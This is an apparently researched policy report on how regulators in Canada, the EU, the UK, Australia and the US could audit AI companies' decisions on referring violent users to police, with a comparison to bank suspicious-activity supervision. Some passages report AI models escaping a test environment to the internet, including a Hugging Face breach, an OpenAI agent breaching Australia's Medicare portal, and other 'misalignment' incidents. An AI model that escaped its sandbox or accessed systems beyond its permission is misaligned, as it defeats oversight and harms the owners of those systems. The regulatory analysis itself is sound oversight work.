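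The bill's first-reading text defines a chatbot service as a publicly available AI system that converses in natural language and can simulate a sustained human-like relationship with a user. ChatGPT probably fits this definition, but a bot that only tracks parcels probably doesn't. The duties would apply to chatbots above a user threshold that cabinet has yet to set, and to smaller ones that cabinet designates as risky. The bill excludes private messages on social media but not conversations with a chatbot.

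Sections 48 to 57 set out what the operator of a regulated chatbot must do:

- take adequate measures against the chatbot communicating harmful content, plus any measures that regulations specify (sections 49 and 50)
- make the chatbot interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, kill or seriously injure, and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available at that moment (section 51)
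- take any further measures that regulations specify for those emergencies (section 52)
- reduce the risk that the chatbot poses as a human or a licensed professional, manipulates users emotionally, or encourages violence or suicide (sections 53 and 54)
- publish user guidelines, let users report failures, and provide a contact person for complaints (sections 55 to 57).

Section 51 would be the easiest of these to audit because a tester can see whether the chatbot interrupts. Section 49 would be harder. The bill lists factors for deciding whether social media measures are adequate, including their effectiveness, the size of the service and the operator's means. It lists none for chatbots, so an auditor would have even less guidance.

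Under section 12, nothing in the Act requires operators to search proactively for harmful content. A company must still detect some dangerous statements to comply with section 51, since a chatbot can't interrupt a user whose intention it hasn't recognised. But software could do this without an employee seeing the conversation.

### No duty to call the police

Section 17 of Bill C-34 requires a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to issue guidelines on when operators should notify the RCMP, but the bill does not require companies to refer anyone to the police. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This is close to the banks' test for suspicious transactions, which the June 2025 account would very probably have met.

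A company could ignore the guidelines without breaking the law, because penalties apply only to breaches of the Act, its regulations and the Commission's orders. An auditor could still use the guidelines as an official standard and report where a company's protocol differs from them. The Commission must consult the RCMP and the privacy commissioner before issuing the guidelines.

The bill postpones the decision about a mandatory duty. Within three years of the relevant section taking effect, the minister must start a review that recommends whether to impose one. The Commission might try to act sooner under section 52, which lets it specify measures for users who express an intention to kill. But a company could fairly reply that Parliament would not have ordered a review of the question if it had already let the regulator decide it.

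Each operator would also have to submit a digital safety plan to the Commission and publish a version of it. For chatbots, section 58 requires the plan to include the operator's risk assessment, its measures, and evidence of how well they work. The plan must describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that the operator uses to decide whether to notify police, so a company without criteria could comply by saying it has none. The plan must also give the number of notifications, the agencies notified and the circumstances of each.

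Social media companies face almost the same wording in section 42(1)(g) to (i), except that their resource figures must include what they spend on automated decision-making. Chatbot operators need only report the resources they use to meet their listed duties. Police referral isn't one of those duties, so a chatbot company could argue that its figures need not include the people who review violent users.

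The record-keeping duty in Section 25 has the same problem. It makes operators keep the records needed to determine whether they are complying with the Act. The files an auditor would most want, those on users the company decided not to report, may fall outside that requirement.

Inspectors could use the safety plan to examine a company's referral decisions indirectly. The plan must describe the criteria the company actually applies, and making a false or misleading statement to the Commission is punishable. An inspector could therefore ask for a sample of referral decisions to check that the description is true. That would amount to a conformity audit, and the inspector could not order the company to adopt a better protocol.

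Outside researchers would get much less access. The Commission could accredit research organisations and order companies to give them data listed in an inventory attached to the plan. For chatbots, that inventory excludes the content of conversations between users and the chatbot, so a university could not use this route to sample closed cases.

### Inspectors, orders and penalties

The Government of Canada's summary, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, lists "auditing for compliance" among the Commission's functions. The bill itself provides for most of the powers an audit needs:

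| Power | Provision for chatbots in Bill C-34 | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Sections 73 and 80 | The demand must relate to compliance with the Act |
| Preserve records | Section 25 | No fixed period, and no express rule for banned users' conversations |
| Question under oath | Section 73 | Hard to enforce against people abroad |
| Enter premises | Sections 77 to 79 | Needs consent or a warrant |
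| Run tests | None expressly | Inspectors may use computers on site to examine information |
| Commission an expert report at the company's cost | None expressly | Possibly available through a compliance order |
| Order changes | Sections 81 and 82 | Needs reasonable grounds to believe that the operator has broken the Act |
| Fine | Sections 88 and 107 | The operator can plead due diligence |
| Publish | Sections 106, 117 and 118 | Mainly violations, undertakings and official reports |

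Inspectors could bring other people with them, such as an engineer or a threat assessor. Under section 80, they could also demand documents from anyone who holds them, without a warrant.

Preservation rules are stricter for social media than for chatbots. Section 41 requires a social media platform that blocks violent content in Canada to keep it for a year. If a similar rule had covered OpenAI's ban in June 2025, the conversations would still have existed when the attack took place eight months later. The Commission could set retention periods for chatbot operators by regulation, but only for records relevant to the operators' duties.

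The bill's lack of a testing power could cause disputes. Running 200 scripted conversations through a classifier produces new information, and a company could argue that the bill lets inspectors examine only what already exists. The Commission could hire people to test the chatbot through ordinary accounts, but they would not see the classifier's scores. It could also try to include tests or an expert report in a compliance order, but only once it had reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the Act. Auditors most need such work earlier, to find out whether there is a problem. Parliament could add a testing power with a short amendment.

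The maximum penalty for a violation is $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A court could fine the operator up to $20 million or 5% for obstructing an inspector, misleading the Commission or disobeying an order. An operator could therefore be fined more for hiding a problem than for having one, which is what an auditor should want. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association worries that companies will suppress controversial but lawful expression to avoid fines, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*.

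Large penalties also carry a legal risk. Department of Justice Canada explains that the constitutional protections for people charged with an offence can apply when a fine has a punitive purpose or is out of proportion to regulatory aims. This may be why the bill states that its administrative penalties are meant to promote compliance and not to punish.

Cabinet would appoint the Commission's three to five full-time members for renewable terms of up to five years and could remove them only for cause. Until three members were in office, the chairperson alone could exercise all the Commission's powers. Cabinet could make operators pay all or part of the Commission's costs but has not set the charges. If the minister requested a report, such as one on OpenAI's referrals, the minister would have to table it in Parliament within 15 sitting days of receiving it, whereas the Canadian institute's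 review has no such deadline.

These terms would make the Commission more independent than the institute, although Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC* reports that the digital-rights group OpenMedia wants it to have even more independence. Employees could also write to the Commission and ask it to keep their identities confidential. Had this option existed in June 2025, the OpenAI staff who wanted to alert the police could have taken their concerns to the Commission.

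### The decisions left for later

The main criticism of the bill is that it leaves too much undecided. Roughly 50 decisions remain open, including which chatbots the law covers, with 19 left to cabinet and 31 to the Commission (Geist, 2026, *The Law to Be Named Later*). Cabinet must also appoint the Commission, which then has to hire staff and consult the public on its regulations. In Canadian Lawyer's *Details are vague about how Bill C-34 will ban kids*, the internet lawyer Maanit Zemel describes the bill as "fragments of a plan to maybe do something in the future". Collins (2026) reports in *MPs eager to move forward on C-34* that the Conservative critic Rachael Thomas sees "big questions" about the scope of the Commission's authority.

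The government replies that a regulator has to come first. According to Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), when the culture minister, Marc Miller, was asked what standards would exempt a platform from the bill's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, he said Canada needed "a regulator in place that can put together precisely these guidelines". One government MP claimed that settling every issue in the bill would make it 1,500 pages long, a figure Geist finds implausible. Canadian Heritage promises in its *Question Period Note* (2026) that the Commission "will set clear rules for platforms".

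Both sides have a point about audits. Classifier tests and retention periods change too often to write into a statute, and the bill already includes powers to summon witnesses and demand documents. However, those powers are of little use until cabinet decides which chatbots they cover. Conservative MP Jacob Mantle told the House that, by the government's own estimates, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to be ready to issue rules or guidance. Miller has said the government is moving as quickly as possible but has given no date, according to Global News' *Miller says government moving quickly but no timeline for new digital regulator*.

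In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) supports the legal duty to act responsibly and objects mainly to passing a law before anyone knows what it requires. The committee could address part of his objection by naming the largest chatbots in the bill and writing the duty to keep referral records into section 25.

### Powers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, the adaptable models that chatbots run on. The European Commission can demand documents from their developers, test a model through a technical connection or its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. Bill C-34 lacks these testing powers. The Commission can also require changes or restrict a model's sale, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But its powers concern models, especially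 the large-scale risks of the most capable ones, so officials would have to interpret them broadly to examine a decision about one user.

The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine", which put it in the law's strictest tier (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot designated under the Act, and OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI must now assess and reduce risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data.

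Under this law the Commission can demand information, inspect premises, and require companies to give it access to their databases and explain their algorithms. It can interview people only if they consent, a weaker power than the one in Bill C-34. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide revenue.

The new duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Someone could describe an attack to ChatGPT for several evenings without using that function. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many questions about the designation to be answered only as the Commission supervises the company. The Digital Services Act also requires hosting services, which store content for users, to tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life. Designation as a search engine doesn't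 settle whether that duty covers private conversations with a chatbot.

### Powers in the UK, Australia and the United States

The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. By issuing an information notice, it can require a company to run a test and let officials watch remotely, and to name a senior manager who may be prosecuted if the company doesn't answer properly. Ofcom can also interview staff, enter premises and conduct audits. If it suspects a failure, it can appoint a "skilled person" to investigate, or make the company appoint one, at the company's expense. A regulator short of engineers could use this power to have a classifier examined before proving that anything is wrong.

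The British law covers chatbots that search the web, let users share content with one another, or produce pornography. A chatbot that only talks privately to one user can fall outside it, and in February 2026 the government promised to close this gap. The Act deals mainly with illegal content and content that harms children, so although Ofcom has strong powers, it would lack a standard for judging OpenAI's referral threshold.

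Australia's eSafety Commissioner can issue notices requiring companies to explain how they meet the government's published safety expectations. The expectations aren't binding, but companies that refuse to answer face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. In October 2025 the commissioner sent notices to four makers of AI companions, including Character.AI. The companies write the answers themselves, so officials would still need to check them against logs.

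The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on a broad ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. In 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026).

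The FTC can ask American courts to enforce its demands against people and records in the United States, which no Canadian body can do directly. Its cases depend on what a company told consumers or how it harmed them. If a company promised to report credible threats and its files showed that it routinely didn't, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. The FTC would find it harder to pursue a company that had promised nothing. State disclosure laws may help the FTC by putting more of these promises in writing.

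| Law | Chatbots covered in early December 2026 | Example of use on an AI product or company |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's Bill C-34 | None, as it is not yet law | None |
| EU AI Act | The models behind most major chatbots | Power to fine dates only from August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | ChatGPT's search function, and chatbots built into other designated services | Compulsory request to Microsoft about Bing's AI features (2024), investigation of X over Grok (2026) |
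| UK Online Safety Act | At least those with search, content sharing or pornography | Investigation of X over Grok (2026) |
| Australia's Online Safety Act | AI companions and other chatbots, under notices and industry codes | Notices to four companion companies (2025) |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Chatbots generally, through consumer protection | Orders to seven companies (2025), subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) |

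None of the examples in the table is an audit of how a company decides whether to call the police.

### When the company, its staff and its logs are abroad

Bill C-34 would give the Digital Safety Commission the same power to summon witnesses as a Canadian superior court, but such a court can't force OpenAI's staff in California to come to Canada and testify. A Canadian warrant doesn't authorise a search in California either. The bill treats remote access to a computer as entry to a place, but doesn't say whether a justice of the peace may authorise access to a server in another country.

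Demands for documents work better across borders. In *British Columbia v. Brecknell* (2018), the province's court of appeal held that a judge could order the American website Craigslist to produce records even though it had only a virtual presence there. Enforcing such an order is harder if the company has no staff or property in Canada.

A Canadian regulator can ask an American court for help. US law allows federal judges to order people to give evidence for use in a foreign proceeding, and in *Intel v. AMD* (2004) the US Supreme Court applied this to an investigation by the European Commission. But the judge can refuse, and the company can appeal. American law also restricts when communications providers may give the contents of users' messages to foreign governments. It is unsettled whether that restriction covers conversations with a chatbot, so a company that doesn't want to hand them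 over could argue that it does.

Foreign companies have resisted such demands before. Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring its requests for information, but 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in a US court, refused to pay. Australia had more success with X, whose predecessor Twitter had not fully answered questions about child abuse material. X argued that Twitter's obligation had ended when the two companies merged, but the Federal Court rejected this in 2024 and upheld a penalty of A$610,500.

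OpenAI has more to lose in Canada than 4chan has in Britain. It has paying customers in Canada and wants good relations with the government, so it would probably answer most lawful demands. It would be most likely to withhold the few documents that could damage it in the American lawsuits. British courts can order internet providers to block a service that defies Ofcom, but Bill C-34 has no equivalent power, and few governments would want to block a tool that millions of people use at work.

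Lawmakers can reduce the problem in advance. The Digital Services Act requires companies based outside the EU to appoint a legal representative there, who can be held liable if the company breaks the rules. Canada could adopt a similar requirement and also require companies to make logs about Canadian users available from within the country. Neither requirement would force an executive in San Francisco to attend a hearing in Ottawa, but the Commission could agree to take evidence by video.

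### One finding, from notice to retest

A hypothetical case shows how the remedies in Bill C-34 could be used together. It has to concern section 51, the duty to interrupt a user in crisis, because the Commission could not cite any provision against a company for declining to call the police.

Suppose the Commission's testers hold 200 conversations in which a user states an intention to kill someone. The chatbot interrupts and offers human help in 150 (75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 80%). It also interrupts four of 200 harmless conversations, most of them with people writing fiction.

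An inspector then demands the change history of the software that triggers the interruptions and finds that engineers raised the cut-off in March after users complained. The company can escape a penalty by proving that it took due care, but this is difficult because it chose to accept more misses in order to reduce complaints.

The Commission serves a notice of violation that states what the company did, which section it broke and the proposed penalty. The company can pay, contest the notice or offer an undertaking, a binding promise that ends the penalty proceedings. If it contests the notice, the Commission decides whether a violation is more likely than not. Meanwhile, the Commission can order the company to fix the chatbot.

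A useful order sets a result and a deadline. This one gives the company 60 days to make the chatbot interrupt at least 90% of dangerous conversations and no more than 5% of harmless ones. The company chooses the method, and its engineers may find something better than restoring the old cut-off.

For the retest, the Commission writes new scripts of similar difficulty, since the company may have tuned the chatbot on the old ones. The chatbot now interrupts 188 of 200 dangerous conversations, or 94%, with a confidence interval that starts just below 90%. The order should have specified whether its 90% threshold applies to the measured rate, in which case the chatbot passes, or to the lower end of the interval, in which case it narrowly fails.

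In this case the ambiguity doesn't matter, because the chatbot also interrupts 30 of the 200 harmless conversations, or 15%. The company has caught more dangerous users largely by interrupting more people. The Commission can give the company more time or take the order to the Federal Court, where it can be enforced like one of the court's own orders. Each further day of violation can bring a separate penalty.

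Even if the company then trains its software to consider the whole conversation and passes a second retest on both measures, the Commission should test again without notice six months later, in case somebody has raised the cut-off again.

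## What company reports can and cannot prove

Canada's Bill C-34 would let inspectors demand a company's records. California and New York have chosen a lighter approach, regulation by disclosure. A company publishes its own safety policy and reports serious incidents to an official body, and it faces a penalty if it breaks the policy or misleads people about it. This approach requires few staff, and officials do not have to decide in advance what good practice looks like. But they can check a company's claims only if they have other evidence to compare them with.

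### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Most of its provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). The act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

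*Senate Bill No. 53*, which California enacted in 2025, requires these large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. With each new frontier model, developers must also publish a summary of the risk assessments they carried out under the framework, along with the results.

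A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that cap is 0.2% of revenue, compared with up to 3% under Bill C-34.

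SB 53 gives officials no power to enter offices, question staff, run tests or demand logs. The attorney general can subpoena records under California's general law on state investigations, but only to pursue a suspected violation, not to make routine checks. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law does not require them.

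The law also barely covers dangerous users. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar's account even if it had been in force in June 2025.

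### New York, Illinois and companion chatbots

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

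New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days (Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It also creates an office to administer the law within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The office can write rules and enforce some provisions, while the attorney general enforces others (Davis Polk's *New York joins California*). Large developers will pay for the office, which will publish annual reports from 2028 (Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). A permanent office that reads every developer's reports should become good at spotting weak ones. California's disaster agency may find this harder, since it mostly handles fires, floods and earthquakes.

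Illinois has adopted a similar framework, which, like the other two, was modelled on catastrophic risk and not on police referrals.

California's SB 243, also passed in 2025, deals more directly with safety protocols. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, publish its details, and show those users a notice pointing them to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report the number of these notices each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The law calls the notices referrals, but they go to the user, not to the police.

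| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 for most provisions | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026, with annual reports from July 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Suicide Prevention |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Yearly |
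| Who enforces it | Attorney general | New office and attorney general | Injured users, through the courts |

The number of crisis notices will be hard to interpret. Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots differ widely in how often they repeat a recommendation to seek help. If every recommendation counted as a notice, the same suicidal user could add about ten to one company's total and one or two to another's. A high total could also mean that a chatbot has many suicidal users, or that it shows the notice to people who don't need it. The state would need to know how many users expressed suicidal thoughts and how many of them received at least one notice.

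### "Trust but verify" and the choice of yardstick

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make the best-developed case for regulation by disclosure. They warn that lawmakers may entrench bad rules by acting too early or leave the public exposed by waiting. SB 53 offers a way to learn in the meantime. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify their claims. Lawmakers can then use that evidence to write better rules.

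The report acknowledges that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also discloses that one author now works at Anthropic, another now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has since joined OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in the outcome.

In September 2026 a dispute about OpenAI showed how verification can work without inspectors. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with the law, committing itself to rate each new model from one to three on its risk of cyberattacks, weapons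 of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The documents accompanying the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such ratings.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, which it had used to assess GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. This answer is incomplete because, according to the Midas Project, the older framework does not assess loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also warns that the older one may define catastrophic risk differently, so a rating under one does not automatically count as a rating under the other.

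The Midas Project found the gap using only public documents, but those documents cannot show whether OpenAI skipped the assessments or did them and left out the ratings. Either could violate SB 53, which requires a developer both to follow its framework and to publish summaries of the assessment results, but skipping the assessments would be far more serious. The attorney general would need internal records to find out which happened. No enforcement action appears to have become public by early December 2026.

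Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that under SB 53 "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A promise to give every model a numerical rating is much easier to break than a promise to "consider risks carefully", so the penalties give companies a reason to promise less. SB 53 limits this problem by prescribing the topics a framework must cover and requiring companies to publicly justify material changes to it, but it doesn't set a minimum standard for any topic.

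A disclosure law for police referrals would have the same weakness if companies set their own thresholds. Regulators can let companies choose their methods while defining the terms of the report, including what counts as a referral, when a case begins and which outcomes to record. Canada's proposed digital safety plans would require some referral figures, but these can be compared between companies only if every company counts the same thing.

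In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws. According to Ramos, one establishes a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. Such auditors could check the evidence behind a company's published claims, although an audit against a framework the company wrote would still mainly test whether the company followed it.

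### Incidents that companies report themselves

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet. The incident included a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September OpenAI published six more reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models and said it would release such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). By mid-October the total was 19, with most cases dating from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

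These reports are good evidence that the incidents happened, because a company has little reason to invent embarrassing ones, but they are poor evidence of how many others there were. A company that searches its logs thoroughly will find more incidents than one that barely looks, so a regulator who ranked companies' safety by these totals would reward the company that barely looked. Anthropic's overlooked fourth incident shows that even a company that intends to disclose everything can miss a case.

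In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

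SB 53 would probably not have made OpenAI report the Medicare breach. Under the law, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. The term also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A breach with minor effects would be hard to fit into that definition. Even if it did fit, OpenAI would have had to report it to California, not Australia.

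SB 53's 15-day deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that is slow to examine its logs gets more time. If the 15 days had started on the day of the breach, they would have expired by the middle of July at the latest. Requiring developers to look for incidents would help. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* called for SB 53 to require monitoring for potential serious incidents while developers train and evaluate frontier models. For incidents like the Medicare breach, a law would also need to require notifying whoever owns the affected system.

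### OpenAI's 200 police referrals

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI published *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, which contains the company's first prominent figure for police referrals. OpenAI said it made "over 200" in the third quarter and that they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the post does not break the total down by country, agency or type of threat, and gives no figure for arrests or for any earlier quarter.

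ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February, so 200 referrals is about one for every 4.5 million users. Good and bad systems could both produce that rate. If 250 users were dangerous that quarter and 180 of the 200 referrals were about them, OpenAI would have reported 72% of the dangerous users, and 90% of its referrals would have been right. If instead 4,000 users were dangerous and only 20 of the referrals were about them, OpenAI would have reported 0.5% of the dangerous users, and 90% of its referrals would have been wrong.

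A regulator would need several other numbers to interpret the 200:

| Figure to set beside the referrals | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Different users referred | Whether several reports about one person inflate the total |
| Users in each country | Whether the company reports less in some countries than in others |
| Accounts banned for violence | How often the company bans a user without telling the police |
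| Cases escalated for detailed investigation | How selective the final decision is |
| Cases that staff wanted to refer but managers turned down | Whether managers overrule specialists |
| Hours from the user's message to the police report | Whether referrals arrive in time to be useful |
| Police findings, including "no danger found" | How many referrals were false alarms |
| Known attackers whom the company never referred | Some of the misses |

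Changes in referral numbers over time will need the same care. If OpenAI reports 300 referrals next quarter, it may have improved its classifiers, loosened its criteria or gained users. Referrals could also fall even if the danger has not. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will soon be able to end a conversation automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, which would leave reviewers with less text on which to base a referral.

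OpenAI's post links to two news reports as examples of successful referrals. One covers a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, so police must have arrested him around 20 June. OpenAI therefore made that referral before the third quarter began, and it is not one of the 200.

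The Brazilian case also shows why arrests are a poor measure of success. The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police could not see what he was responding to. A referral can also succeed without an arrest, for example if officers take a distressed person to hospital. To measure success, police would have to record what they found at each visit, using categories agreed in advance, and check again some months later.

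OpenAI has made its promise easier to test. In August 2025 it wrote that it "may" refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, states that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. An auditor who found a case that met this test but was not reported could now record a breach. Calculating how often OpenAI keeps its promise would require the total number of cases that met the test, which OpenAI has not published.

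The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. It has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to any particular figure.

### Checking a report against other records

Suppose a company reports that it made 40 referrals to Canadian police in six months. The regulator asks the company for the date, agency and reference number of each, and asks police forces for every report they received from the company. It finds 34 matching referrals, six that appear only in the company's records and three only in the police's.

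The six reports that appear only in the company's records may have gone to the wrong force or to an inbox that nobody reads, so the company may have counted them truthfully even though they did no good. The three that appear only in police records may be phone calls that an employee forgot to log. Some mismatches will be harmless, since police may have recorded a report as an American tip because it came through the FBI. The regulator has to trace all nine before it draws any conclusion about the company's honesty.

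Police records can also reveal cases that the company did not report. Officers sometimes find chatbot conversations on a suspect's phone or contact the company before it contacts them. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests from governments between January and June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Some were probably about missing or suicidal people. For any that concerned a potential attacker, a regulator could ask whether OpenAI's system had already flagged the account and, if so, why nobody had called the police.

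Complaints are more useful for finding false alarms. OpenAI lets banned users appeal, so a regulator could read a sample of successful appeals and check whether the company had also reported any of those users to the police. But someone the police quietly looked into may never learn that a chatbot company reported them, and a frightened family may not know where to complain. So a low number of complaints is weak evidence that a company makes few mistakes.

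Employees can point to records that an outsider would not know to request. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If the company punishes such an employee, it must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so even without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections would probably not have covered OpenAI's staff if they had complained in June 2025 about the decision not to call the police, because the account did not involve a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. A whistleblower law for safety protocols would need to explicitly cover complaints about missed referrals.

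Logs provide the most direct check on a report, and the regulator has to compare the two in both directions. It picks some of the 40 referrals in the report and looks for the underlying files, which would expose invented or duplicated cases but not anything the company left out. To find omissions, it samples escalated cases from the logs and checks whether each one appears in the report with the right outcome. It should also recalculate the total from the raw records, since the company may have excluded a product or a country by mistake.

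Without legal powers, a regulator could still compare the company's total with police records, but it could not force the company to hand over the logs. Weichel reported that British Columbia says OpenAI refused to share even one user's chat history.

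## How regulators check suspicion reporting by banks and online platforms

Bank supervisors already do much of what a regulator of AI companies would have to do. A bank's software flags a small number of transactions from millions, employees decide which of them look suspicious, and the bank reports those to the authorities. Supervisors check these decisions, including those not to report. Anti-money-laundering supervision is therefore the closest working model for auditing a safety protocol, and it has existed long enough that regulators can learn from some of its failures.

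### From alert to report

Suppose a clothing wholesaler deposits $9,500 in cash at an American bank on each of six consecutive days. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so the amounts suggest that the wholesaler wants to avoid a report. The bank's monitoring software applies rules, which bankers call scenarios. One of them raises an alert when an account receives several deposits just under $10,000.

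An analyst compares the deposits with what the bank knows about the customer. If the wholesaler sells to market traders who pay in cash, the analyst may close the alert. Otherwise an investigator looks further, and one person or a committee decides whether to file a suspicious activity report. The bank must file if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that transactions totalling $5,000 or more involve illegal activity or an attempt to evade the reporting rules. It does not have to confirm the underlying crime, according to the FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of a manual for examiners from the joint council of US bank regulators. (The BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering.)

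The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the American financial intelligence unit. Such units collect and analyse reports of suspicion for a country. Canada's unit, FINTRAC, also supervises the banks that report to it.

| Step | Bank | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A scenario raises an alert | The harm-detection system raises a flag |
| First review | An analyst compares the activity with the customer's profile | A reviewer reads the flagged conversation |
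| Decision | An investigator recommends, and a decision-maker or committee decides | Senior staff decide on hard cases |
| Report | The bank files within 30 days, and telephones the police at once if the matter is urgent | The company contacts the police under its own rules |
| Recipient | FinCEN, whose database investigators can search | A police force, directly |
| Afterwards | The bank keeps watching the account and reports continuing activity | The company usually bans the user and looks for new accounts |

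A report to FinCEN rarely leads to a visit from an officer, so a mistaken one usually does less harm than a mistaken police referral. This helps explain why banks can use a low threshold. An AI company that adopted "reason to suspect" but still reported directly to local police would frighten more people with police visits than one would expect from the banks' experience.

The 30-day deadline starts when a reviewer concludes that the activity is suspicious, not when the software raises the alert, so a bank with a long queue gets more time. The FFIEC does expect the bank to finish its review within a reasonable period. A rule for violent threats would need a deadline that starts when the threat is flagged.

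### How examiners test a bank

US banks must have their anti-money-laundering programmes independently tested, by internal auditors or an outside firm. Government examiners read the results and decide how far to trust them. For example, they may rely on a bank's audit of its cash reports but reject its audit of suspicious activity monitoring because the auditors covered too little, according to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2025), which supervises national banks.

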